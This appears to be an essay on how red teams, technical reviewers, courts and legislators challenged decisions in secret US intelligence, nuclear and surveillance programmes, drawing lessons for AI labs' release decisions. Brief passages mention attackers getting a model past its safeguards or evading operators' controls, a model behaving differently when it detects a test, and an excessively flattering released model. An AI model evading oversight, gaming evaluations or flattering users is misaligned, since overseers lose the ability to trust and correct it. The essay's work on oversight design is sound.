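US intelligence also failed to predict the 1973 war, and its director, William Colby, asked for a permanent way to challenge the consensus. His staff spent a year interviewing managers. Most preferred to leave the matter to the existing system. Several made reasonable objections, including that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows it is a role, and that policymakers would not know what to do with a contrary paper that nobody believed. The staff also observed that the options managers found most acceptable were the least likely to have any real effect. Marchio found no record that Colby made a decision.

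The experiment that did go ahead in 1976 began with President Gerald Ford's advisory board of outsiders, which thought the official estimates understated the Soviet threat and pressed for a competing analysis. George H. W. Bush, who had succeeded Colby, agreed. Government analysts formed the A teams, while Bush and a committee of the board chose outsiders for three B teams. The B teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the much broader question of Soviet objectives. It produced a long polemic against the government's analysts, which somebody soon leaked.

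The name Team B now usually means the Pipes panel, whose members largely shared a hawkish view of the Soviet Union before they saw the files. Anne Cahn's history of the episode compares the panel's predictions with what happened. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235. When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might already be in service. A later CIA review found that the official estimates of the period had also been too high, so Team B pushed the government's analysts further into an error they were already making.

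The panel had access to secret material, and its members' careers did not depend on the CIA. But the people who wanted a grimmer estimate had helped choose them. A lab could make the same mistake in the other direction by picking outside reviewers known to favour fast releases.

### The doubts about Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgement, on Iraq's weapons. The estimate, written in about three weeks, concluded that Iraq had biological weapons. It relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about working on mobile laboratories for making them.

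The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on the intelligence failures, reported in 2005 that some people inside the system had doubted the source known as Curveball. German intelligence had kept American officers from questioning him directly. The one American official who had met him was worried about his reliability, and a CIA division chief heard from a German contact that he might be a fabricator. These doubts did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA's two most senior officials told the commission that they did not remember hearing the doubts.

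The day before Powell's speech, the official who had met Curveball set out his concerns in an email. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that the people in charge probably did not care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The Senate Intelligence Committee published the exchange in 2004. The dissent was sincere and came from the person best placed to object, but it failed because he could send it only to someone who had no duty to pass it on.

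The estimate included dissenting views on another question, whether Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case that it was. Energy Department specialists thought that aluminium tubes, which other agencies linked to uranium enrichment, were probably for another purpose. They were right, but the majority's conclusion stood.

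The commission recommended a formal system of contrarian analysis by groups "licensed to be troublesome", and said these groups must not argue only for a harder line, as Team B had. But a contrarian who saw only Curveball's reports would have had few grounds for challenging them, because they were detailed and consistent enough to persuade experts, and the important facts concerned Curveball himself.

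### The odds on bin Laden

In the spring of 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, collected published accounts of what President Obama's advisers told him about the odds. The leader of the CIA team that had pursued bin Laden was 95% sure. The agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%, and most others said about 80%. A red team told to be sceptical gave the lowest estimate, 30% or 40%. Obama found the range confusing and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

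Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker should combine such figures into a single estimate, giving more weight to the more credible ones. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the answer is their average, 69%. They think the red team's 40% deserved less weight because the team's instructions had biased it downwards. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. By either average, Obama's fifty-fifty was too low for the evidence he had been given, and the red team may have helped to lower it.

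If readers discount a red team's probability estimate, its members have a reason to exaggerate, and readers then have a reason to discount it further. It would be better to ask the red team for the strongest case against the estimate under review and then, separately, for the probability its members believe.

By most accounts, yet another group reviewed the evidence in the last days before the raid, and its lowest estimate was also about 40%. Obama went ahead, and bin Laden was there. One success cannot show that 95% was a better estimate than 40%. It does illustrate when a lower number can change a decision. Let *p* be the probability that bin Laden was in the compound, *B* the value of finding him there and *C* the cost of raiding the wrong house. A raid is worthwhile if

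*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

At 69%, this holds if *B* is more than about 0.45 times *C*. At 40%, *B* must be more than 1.5 times *C*. The red team's doubt would change the decision only if the ratio of *B* to *C* fell between those two values. If Obama thought that finding bin Laden would do twice as much good as a mistaken raid would do harm, he could have accepted the red team's figure and still ordered the raid.

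### What the critics lacked

None of these cases shows an organised challenge producing a better decision. They probably make such challenges look less effective than they are, because successes, such as a critic persuading an analyst to rewrite a paragraph, don't lead to inquiries. But the failures have enough in common to suggest what critics need.

First, critics need time. The last email about Curveball came a day before the speech, and the last review of the Abbottabad evidence came when the raid force was ready. Several of the managers Colby's staff interviewed wanted challenge to start as early as possible, while analysts were still forming their views. Early access alone did not help the Israeli navy, but a critic brought in late has to ask leaders to abandon a plan they have already committed to.

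Critics also need the raw evidence. A summary leaves out details its author considered unimportant, and the mistake may be in those details. Someone checking the Iraq estimate, for example, needed to know that almost no American had met the source.

Independence is harder to arrange. An officer who will return to the division he criticises has a reason to be gentle, and Aman's chief at one point decided to make the review unit civilian. Outsiders avoid that problem but can share a bias of their own, as Team B did. A body that does not want a particular answer should therefore choose the critics.

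The cases most clearly lacked a decision-maker who had to reply. Kuperwasser describes the Israeli unit's right to send memos but mentions no duty on anyone to answer them. Colby's staff had considered a stronger arrangement, a compromise proposed in February 1975 under which a devil's advocate would have followed important estimates from start to finish. Where a mistake could do very serious damage, the advocate and the officer in charge would have reported to the director in writing. A written answer does not force a leader to agree, but it makes it harder to claim later that nobody raised the problem.

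### Attacking the model or attacking the decision

In AI labs, red-teaming usually means attacking a model. Testers try to get it to explain how to make a weapon, help with a cyberattack or evade its operators' controls, and the lab then fixes what it can. This work is valuable, but it does not settle whether the lab should release the model.

Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts. A red team assigned to the release decision would ask how many people are likely to try, what they would gain by succeeding, and whether the testers were as skilled as a determined attacker. It would also ask how much another month of work would reduce the rate, and whether the launch date had influenced the threshold for an acceptable result. Testers may have views on these questions, but answering them is not normally their job.

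Anthropic has come closest to red-teaming a decision, with the internal criticism that accompanies its Risk Reports. It also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find faults in the company's own safety work. In 2025 that team reviewed Anthropic's written argument that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, so it was challenging the company's reasoning and not just the model. But the team's members were employees, and the review appeared about five months after the model's release. No frontier lab appears to have published a case in which it assigned people to argue against a launch beforehand and then answered their arguments.

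Some people inside labs have sincere doubts without being assigned to argue against a plan. Some of OpenAI's testers had misgivings about an excessively flattering model in 2025, and the company released it anyway. A lab could find such people by privately asking everyone on a project, before any meeting, how likely they think a serious problem is. It could then give two or three of the most doubtful the full test records while there was still time to change the plan, and require the chief executive to answer their main objections in writing. They would already know the secret, so this would not increase the risk of a leak. They would also share the project's blind spots, which is a reason to add at least one person from outside it.

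Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to give not only a probability but also an estimate of how far it might move if the decision-maker waited for more information. A red team could provide both. It might put the chance of serious harm from a launch at 5%, and expect another month of testing to change that to either 1% or 15%. For these numbers to be consistent, the chance of ending at 15% must be 4/14, or about 29%. If the lab would launch at 5% but not at 15%, there is a 29% chance that the extra month of testing will change its decision, and the chief executive can weigh that against the disadvantages of the delay.

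## Which technical reviewers caught errors inside secret military programmes?

Several secret American programmes have relied on technical reviewers who had access to the secrets. An engineer can test whether a bomb component fails safely by setting fire to it, whereas critics of an intelligence estimate can rarely prove their case before events settle it. Some reviewers found serious errors, but getting an error corrected often took far longer than finding it.

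### Peurifoy's warnings about older nuclear weapons

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through nearly all of its normal arming sequence. Accident reports posted by the National Security Archive indicate that a single switch, set to "safe", kept that bomb from exploding.

A crash or fire can also set off the ordinary explosive around a warhead's plutonium, scattering it without a nuclear explosion. In March 1968, two months after another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, with four bombs aboard, the Defense Department set numerical limits, including a maximum chance of one in a million that an accident would cause a nuclear explosion.

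By 1972, Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, had a way to meet that limit. Its engineers put the firing circuit behind a barrier with two switches, called strong links. One closes only on a coded signal from the operator, and the other only on motion that matches the weapon's flight. They also added a weak link, a part the weapon needs to fire, which fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire would disable the weapon before defeating the switches. The engineers judged that fewer than one in a thousand accidents would defeat a given strong link. If the two fail independently, fewer than one in a million would defeat both.

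Older weapons lacked this design. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, reviewed them within months and concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft posed a high risk. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that two Sandia vice presidents opposed a refit. They argued that it would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would take resources from research. William Stevens was a Sandia safety engineer and an ally of Peurifoy, so his account is partisan, but later official reviews support what he wrote about the delay.

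In November 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote about the concerns to the general who ran the government's weapons programme. He proposed retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four more. Until then, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risk and aircraft to stand on alert with these weapons only where national security absolutely required it. Officials responded mainly by asking for detailed studies. Sandia's staff kept making the case with a display of burned and crushed components, which about 5,000 people had seen by 1990. New weapons with the safer design entered service from 1977, but the government did not start modifying old ones until 1984.

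The Army officers at wartime Oak Ridge did not know the relevant physics. The officials who put Peurifoy off had the facts, but they also had to pay for new weapons and keep bombers ready.

The dispute came to focus on the SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers on alert beside runways, where an engine fire or another aircraft's crash could engulf it in flames. Sandia had worried about the missile since 1974. In 1988 a review panel led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, warned that attention to safety had waned. Senior officials in the Defense and Energy departments then exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive. When the Defense Department agreed to a study, the official in charge of it insisted on numerical probabilities, although the Energy Department had long held that damaged hardware behaved too unpredictably to calculate them.

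Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia in April 1989, while campaigning for a colleague. Peurifoy briefed him, and Glenn agreed to raise the matter with the Secretary of Energy. Moe later briefed the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, but the missiles stayed on alert. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress of their concern, and *The Washington Post* reported the dispute. Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers that June, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

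Internal dissent in those years had put the safer design into new weapons and produced the test results that persuaded Glenn. But it had not taken a dangerous missile off the runways, and Stevens credits its later removal partly to luck and a leak. He also thinks Moe suffered for his persistence. Moe left his consulting firm, which did much of its business with the military.

### What the Drell panel added

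Also in June 1990, the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of the whole arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the review, joined by Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Foster, a former director of a weapons laboratory. They had access to classified material but reported to Congress rather than to the organisations that designed or flew the weapons.

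Cheney gave his order before the panel reported, so the panel did not cause it. A joint study by the two departments confirmed in July that the missile's safety was inadequate, and in December Cheney made the ban permanent. The panel's report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found safety problems beyond one missile. Only 52% of the weapons in the arsenal had the modern protection against accidental detonation. Recent three-dimensional computer calculations had also shown that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than their designers had believed.

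The panel partly blamed the way the government organised its reviews. The service that used a weapon chaired both of the existing joint safety groups, and most of their members usually reported to that service. The panel proposed a red team for each weapon that would include no one from the design team and could go directly to the two Secretaries if a disagreement persisted. It also wanted to require anyone defending a weapon to prove it safe. That rule would have helped Peurifoy, whose opponents could keep a missile on alert while studies continued.

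The panel left the choice of explosive for one new weapon to others. In 1983 the government had decided to build the warhead for the Trident II submarine missile with conventional explosive, and to mount it beside a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The alternative was an explosive that is much harder to set off but heavier for the same energy. Using it would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps 10% of the range, or accepting a smaller yield. The panel set out these trade-offs and asked for a policy review, since someone responsible for defence had to decide whether to accept them.

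The panel published most of its reasoning and put its discussion of individual weapons in a classified section. Citizens could therefore read that half the arsenal fell short of the government's own criteria, but not how to exploit a particular weapon's flaws. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written by critics of the nuclear weapons programme, judged most of the panel's concerns resolved, largely because the government had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War had made those weapons easier to give up, so the panel deserves only part of the credit.

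### SUBSAFE after the loss of USS *Thresher*

The Navy built a permanent system of review into its submarine programme only after the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation, which was that a brazed pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

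The Navy already had evidence of bad joints. During the submarine's last overhaul, inspectors had tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, provided that testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which implies more than 400 in the whole submarine.

Two months after the loss, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow purpose of keeping water out of a submarine and making sure it can surface if water gets in. By 2003 it divided authority among three independent parts of the Navy's headquarters for ship systems:

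- Programme managers control a submarine's cost, schedule and performance.
- Technical authorities set the safety requirements and decide whether to allow an exception.
- A safety and quality office audits shipyards, contractors, engineering offices and headquarters itself.

A manager therefore cannot waive a requirement to save time. Before sea trials, the official who certifies the submarine must also confirm that everyone agrees, or discuss and resolve any disagreement. A second review follows the trials.

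The Navy will not certify work without what it calls objective quality evidence, however good the work is or whoever did it. This evidence consists of records such as weld forms, pressure tests and approved exceptions, which workers sign when they do the work and the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine. An auditor can therefore check whether a joint is sound without having to trust the person who says it is.

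Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan testified that the programme would not have prevented its loss. After a later lecture by Sullivan, DVIDS, a US military news service, reported that the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine.

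This comparison exaggerates what SUBSAFE achieved. Only three of the 16 losses came after 1945, so the rate had already fallen to about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have expected six or seven losses in the following 40 years, and the chance of one or none would have been about 1%. Even this is too favourable to SUBSAFE, because the Navy started the programme in response to the *Thresher*, which guarantees that the earlier period ends with a loss. Without the *Thresher*, the expected number is four or five, and the chance of one or none is about 6%. (These figures assume a steady risk and a fleet of constant size.)

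Submarines probably became safer after 1963, but SUBSAFE was not the only cause. *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety* (Callaghan, 1987) describes improvements in design, construction and operations, and a growing role for Admiral Hyman Rickover's strict management of the nuclear fleet.

The record also provides little evidence about the value of independent auditors, because the Navy did not make the safety office independent until 1985. Around that time, senior engineers reviewed the programme and found that past success had made people complacent. They had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had gone more than 20 years without losing a certified submarine, and its managers could have taken that as proof that the system worked.

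### JASON and its sponsors

JASON, founded in 1959, gives the government reviewers from outside its own departments. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group* describes 30 to 40 scientists, mostly university professors, who spend each summer in California working on questions from government agencies. JASON's steering committee chooses the members. The Defense Department picks its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry, according to Nature's *JASON past present and future* (2017). Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies are classified. JASON receives more requests than it can accept, so it has some choice over its subjects.

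JASON members have also taken up questions on their own initiative. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, from the government watchdog POGO, recounts how in 1967 outside war games suggested that nuclear weapons might help the United States in Vietnam. One member heard a senior officer say that it might be good to use one from time to time. Several members then wrote a classified study, which concluded that using nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage if only the United States did so, and would greatly harm its forces if the other side replied in kind. The study contradicted opinions within the department that paid for much of JASON's work. It is unclear whether the study changed a decision, since the government may never have been close to using the weapons.

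JASON cannot compel anyone to follow its advice or to hand over documents, though an inspector general can often compel the latter. It also depends on funding from the agencies it advises. In 2002 it lost the support of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and had to find another Pentagon sponsor. According to the Nautilus Institute, JASON's budget at the time was $1.5 million from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies.

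In March 2019, two days before the JASON advisory panel's contract expired, the Pentagon said it would not award a new one. It offered to pay for a single study instead, under terms that would have kept other agencies from commissioning their own. The responsible office refused to discuss its reasons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, then decided to renew the contract, a decision Wright (2019) welcomed in *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call*. The House of Representatives later added $3 million for JASON's overheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*.

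JASON chose its own members, so sponsors could not pack it with allies, but they could still stop sponsoring it. It survived because it had other customers and supporters in Congress. A reviewer that works for only one AI lab has no other customers or congressional supporters to keep it going if the lab drops it.

### Sagan's objection

In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan gives reasons to doubt that secretive organisations learn as well as their records suggest. He tested two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. High-reliability theory holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if it has backup systems, disciplined staff and a habit of learning from mistakes. According to normal-accident theory, a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly will eventually have a serious accident, whatever its managers do.

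Sagan thinks the history fits normal-accident theory better. He found that political manoeuvring, and even cover-ups, had limited what the nuclear commands learned from dangerous incidents. Backups can also add dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there as a backup, to report whether an attack had destroyed the early-warning radar. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

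Peurifoy's experience supports Sagan's argument, since some of his own managers resisted a refit that would have implied a past mistake. SUBSAFE is harder to fit to Sagan's argument. The Navy did learn, and its own reviewers noticed when its standards slipped. But it first learned from 129 deaths, after doing too little about the bad joints it had already found. Sagan's theory is also hard to refute, because an accident could still follow a long period without one.

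In a later review, *On the Brink*, Sagan argued that nuclear policy should assume accidents will happen, and that no reasonable goal required keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. This suggests reducing exposure first when a dispute can't be settled quickly. Cheney did so when he took the missiles off the bombers before the joint study finished and without waiting for a new warhead. A lab could likewise restrict a model's permissions while its reviewers still argue about the risk.

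### What AI labs could copy

The reviewers who got results could examine the original evidence, did not need approval from whoever was responsible for the schedule, and could reach someone with the power to stop the work. SUBSAFE's rules provide all three. The Drell panel had them because Congress appointed it, while Peurifoy had no reliable way to reach someone with that power until a senator visited.

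A lab could copy these features before it knows how to measure a model's dangers. One executive could control the launch date, another could have the sole right to grant exceptions to safety requirements, and a third could audit the evidence. At Anthropic, by contrast, the same two people usually decide both whether to go ahead and whether the risk assessment is adequate.

Certification would be harder for AI labs to copy. A weld record is useful because engineers agree on what a sound weld is, and a weld does not behave differently when someone inspects it. A lab can keep signed records showing which version of a model it tested, how, and with what result, but a model that detects a test may still behave differently in use, and there is no settled standard for an acceptable failure rate.

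Numerical risk limits depend most on stable technology. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, explains that designers can claim a one-in-a-million risk without nuclear tests because passive physical features keep a weapon safe. The claim also requires the strong links to fail independently. Suppose that two AI safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, but one in ten of the inputs that defeat the first also defeats the second. Both then fail together once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently, and an attacker will look for the inputs that defeat both. The Drell panel warned that nobody could confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident, even with nuclear weapons.

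Still, the Navy started SUBSAFE before its standards were settled. It changed the certification criterion 37 times in 11 years before turning it into a manual in 1974. Steel and seawater stayed the same while the Navy learned, but a lab may replace its best model within months and would have to revise its requirements while applying them. With so many revisions, it would be very important to require approval for each one from someone other than the person responsible for the launch date.

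## Did lawyers, inspectors, courts and legislators sworn to secrecy correct errors?

Lawyers, judges and legislators who review a secret programme have to decide whether it is lawful and worth having. They have no hardware to test, and they get most of their facts from the people who run the programme. Nearly every kind of US government overseer of secret work dealt at some point with the warrantless surveillance programme that began in October 2001, so we can use it to compare them.

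After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Michael Hayden, the director of the NSA, told the White House that his agency could do nothing more against terrorism within its existing authority. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required a special court's approval for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. On 4 October, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to act without that approval. The agency intercepted international calls and emails when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when, without the content. The government could have asked Congress to change the law. That September, the House intelligence committee had asked the NSA for help with an amendment, but investigators never found out why the idea lapsed.

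### One lawyer, then a second reader

The fullest official public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. Bush himself decided which officials not involved in its day-to-day operations could know of the programme. Until May 2003, the only three people in the Justice Department outside the FBI who knew of it were Attorney General John Ashcroft; James Baker, whose office applied for intelligence warrants; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits.

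Ashcroft certified the programme's legality on the day he learned of it. Yoo's first opinion directly about it came four weeks later. Other lawyers in his office would normally have checked such an opinion, but even his superior, Jay Bybee, did not know it existed and later learned of Yoo's role from the press.

Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to order searches for national security. He did not mention that FISA allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out the leading Supreme Court case on conflicts between presidents and Congress. And he described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinion did not cover what the agency was actually doing. Ashcroft wrote in 2004 that he had misunderstood those activities while he was certifying the programme.

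The programme also had a regular review, which never stopped it. Bush renewed his authorisation about every 45 days, each time based on a new assessment of the terrorist threat. The CIA analysts who wrote the first assessments did not know their purpose. A senior aide added a paragraph recommending the surveillance, using text a White House official had first given him. If the threat did not look compelling enough, CIA lawyers asked for more material. Staff later called the assessments "scary memos", and no director ever refused to sign one. The threat was real, so constant approval doesn't prove carelessness, but nobody in this process had the job of arguing against renewal.

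The errors came to light because of a change of staff. Yoo left in May 2003. By August, 21 months after the opinion was issued, his replacement on the programme, Patrick Philbin, had told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems. Philbin then persuaded David Addington, the vice president's counsel, to admit Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, to the programme. Goldsmith shared Philbin's concerns.

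In early March 2004 Ashcroft fell seriously ill, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the next renewal unless the White House changed some of the activities. On 10 March two of Bush's closest aides took the authorisation to Ashcroft's hospital bed. Ashcroft told them of his own legal concerns and said that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush signed the next day without the department's approval. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted letters of resignation. When Comey met Bush on 12 March, he got the impression that the president's staff had not fully informed Bush of the department's objections.

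Bush gave way within a week. The dispute was apparently about bulk Internet metadata, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet ‘metadata’ logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*. The national security blog emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013) quotes a leaked NSA report that dates the president's withdrawal of this authority to 19 March and the end of collection to 26 March.

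This is the best evidence in the case that people bound to secrecy can correct an error, because no newspaper had yet reported the programme. But the lawyers prevailed only when several senior officials were ready to resign together, a threat that a lone reviewer could not have made. They also changed the legal basis more than the surveillance. In July 2004 the surveillance court approved the collection of Internet metadata under another part of FISA, with added limits, and the NSA resumed collecting it.

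The inspectors general reported that the Justice Department's inspector general thought it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer. Excluding the others did little to keep the programme secret. Hayden explained it to 80 or 90 NSA employees at the outset, so if every insider were equally likely to leak, four more lawyers would have raised the risk by roughly 4%. About 3,000 people had been briefed by January 2007, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), though that total includes some who were officially told only after the programme had leaked. Larry Thompson, deputy attorney general until August 2003, never gained access, even though Ashcroft requested it for him.

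### Legislators without staff

On 25 October 2001 Hayden and White House officials briefed four members of Congress, the senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's intelligence committee. The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members and their staff by January 2007. Seventeen took place in the four years before *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and 32 in the 13 months afterwards, about seven times as many per month.

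Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended one of the early briefings and then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter on 17 July 2003. emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008) reproduces the letter. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that the security rules kept him from consulting staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The digital rights group EFF quotes the journalist James Risen as finding no evidence that Cheney replied.

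After the leak, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years and called the release of the letter disingenuous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Rockefeller insisted that he had made his concerns known. Hayden told the inspectors general that no member had ever suggested stopping the programme. Even if that is true, it need not mean that members approved, because someone who cannot ask a lawyer whether a programme is legal is poorly placed to demand its end.

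The briefing on 10 March 2004 was a worse failure. Hours before the hospital visit, Cheney and other officials told eight congressional leaders about the impasse with the Justice Department, but invited nobody from the department to explain its objections. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, recalled a consensus that the surveillance should continue, but three of the Democrats present later denied there was one.

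The full intelligence committees are better equipped, because they employ lawyers and investigators with security clearances. For example, Senate committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of agency records to examine the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme. In December 2014 the committee published a summary concluding that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about the programme's results. But most members of the committee had learned of the programme only in 2006, four years after it started, and the staff began their main study after the programme had ended.

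Giving a whole committee access doesn't guarantee correction either. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. From 2011 he warned publicly that the government's secret reading of the law would shock people, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining what he meant. By contrast, once newspapers had described the 2001 programme, legislators outside the closed group could object openly. In a letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006), its Republican chairman, Arlen Specter, told Cheney he was writing to establish a public record.

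A lab's safety committee would be in much the same position as Rockefeller if its part-time directors heard only from executives and had no staff of their own.

### A court that hears one side

The Chief Justice selects the 11 federal judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They meet in secret and usually hear only from the government. Judges also issue ordinary search warrants without hearing from the suspect, but a defendant can usually challenge the search at trial. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn of it, so they cannot challenge it.

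The White House at first told the court nothing about the 2001 programme. Baker, the Justice Department official who dealt with the court, discovered it only after noticing strange, unattributed language in a warrant application. In January 2002 officials briefed the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, and Ashcroft stressed that they were not asking for the court's approval. Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, saw the president's authorisation that August but could not keep a copy or discuss it with her colleagues, according to EFF. She asked the government to clear more judges, but it did not, and until January 2006 she remained the only sitting member of the court who knew about the programme.

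Neither judge could stop the programme, but they could protect their own court. Lamberth required the government to bring him every application that contained information from the programme. Kollar-Kotelly went further and made officials remove the information. Baker had to ask his staff to change applications without being able to tell them why.

Later the court gained real authority over the surveillance, and its decisions could depend on which judge reviewed the application. In January 2007 Judge Malcolm Howard accepted a government theory that let NSA officials decide whether they had probable cause to monitor a foreign phone number or email address. When the government applied for renewal, Roger Vinson, the duty judge that week, concluded that FISA required the court to make that decision. The government complied, then persuaded Congress to change the law that August.

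The court's dependence on the government for facts did more damage. The court had allowed the NSA to collect phone records in bulk from May 2006, on condition that analysts search them only for numbers with a reasonable, documented link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records every day with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met that standard. The breach had lasted more than two and a half years. In March Judge Reggie Walton wrote that he no longer trusted the government to do its utmost to comply. He barred the NSA from searching the records without case-by-case approval, except in emergencies, but let it keep collecting them.

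Something similar happened in 2011 under Section 702, a 2008 addition to FISA that lets the government collect foreigners' communications through American companies without individual warrants. The government told the court that it was also picking up messages between people inside the United States, because some Internet traffic travels in bundles. Judge John Bates put the number in the tens of thousands a year and found that the NSA's procedures violated both the statute and the Constitution. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had corrected a substantial misstatement about a major programme. The NSA tightened its rules within weeks, and he approved them.

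In both cases the court kept the secret and imposed a real correction years before Snowden's leak. But it had no investigators and could act only after the government reported its own errors.

In 2015 Congress required the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers, eligible for security clearances, who could argue against the government. The court must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or important question of law. In 2018 these advisers helped persuade the court that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data were inadequate, partly because agents did not have to record their reasons for looking up an American. An appeals panel largely agreed the next year, and the FBI changed its rules.

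The advisers did not take part in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI obtained four successive orders to monitor him. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency, which might have explained some of his meetings with Russians. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about this. An outside adviser who saw only the application would probably have missed the omission, since the application looked complete. Horowitz's team found the errors by examining more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 people.

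Horowitz then tested 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The department later judged only a few of these serious. Even so, nobody had previously compared so many applications with the underlying evidence, and the judges had no way to do so.

### Inspectors who could not see the legal opinion

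An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to its head, and has a legal right to the agency's records. At the NSA this right was of little use at first, because the president did not allow the agency's inspector general to learn of the programme until August 2002. Hayden had to make a case to the White House for including him.

The inspector general's office then carried out three investigations and ten reviews. In 2005 its staff found that typing errors had put the wrong phone numbers or email addresses under surveillance, and that the NSA had kept monitoring others after it should have stopped. The office recommended that Hayden report violations to the president. It found no intentional misuse.

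But the inspector general could not see the legal opinion the programme rested on. According to emptywheel, he and an NSA lawyer asked Philbin for it on 8 December 2003, but Addington, who had turned up unexpectedly, refused and said any request had to come from Hayden. The NSA's top lawyer had earlier asked to read the opinion, and Addington had read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line. The inspector general could therefore check whether the NSA was following the president's orders but not whether the orders were lawful. Anthropic's yearly outside review of procedural compliance has a similar limit.

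The joint inquiry of 2009 was broader because Congress had required it by law after the programme became public. The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, Addington, Tenet and Bush's chief of staff either declined to be interviewed or did not respond. As a result, nobody could establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more lawyers.

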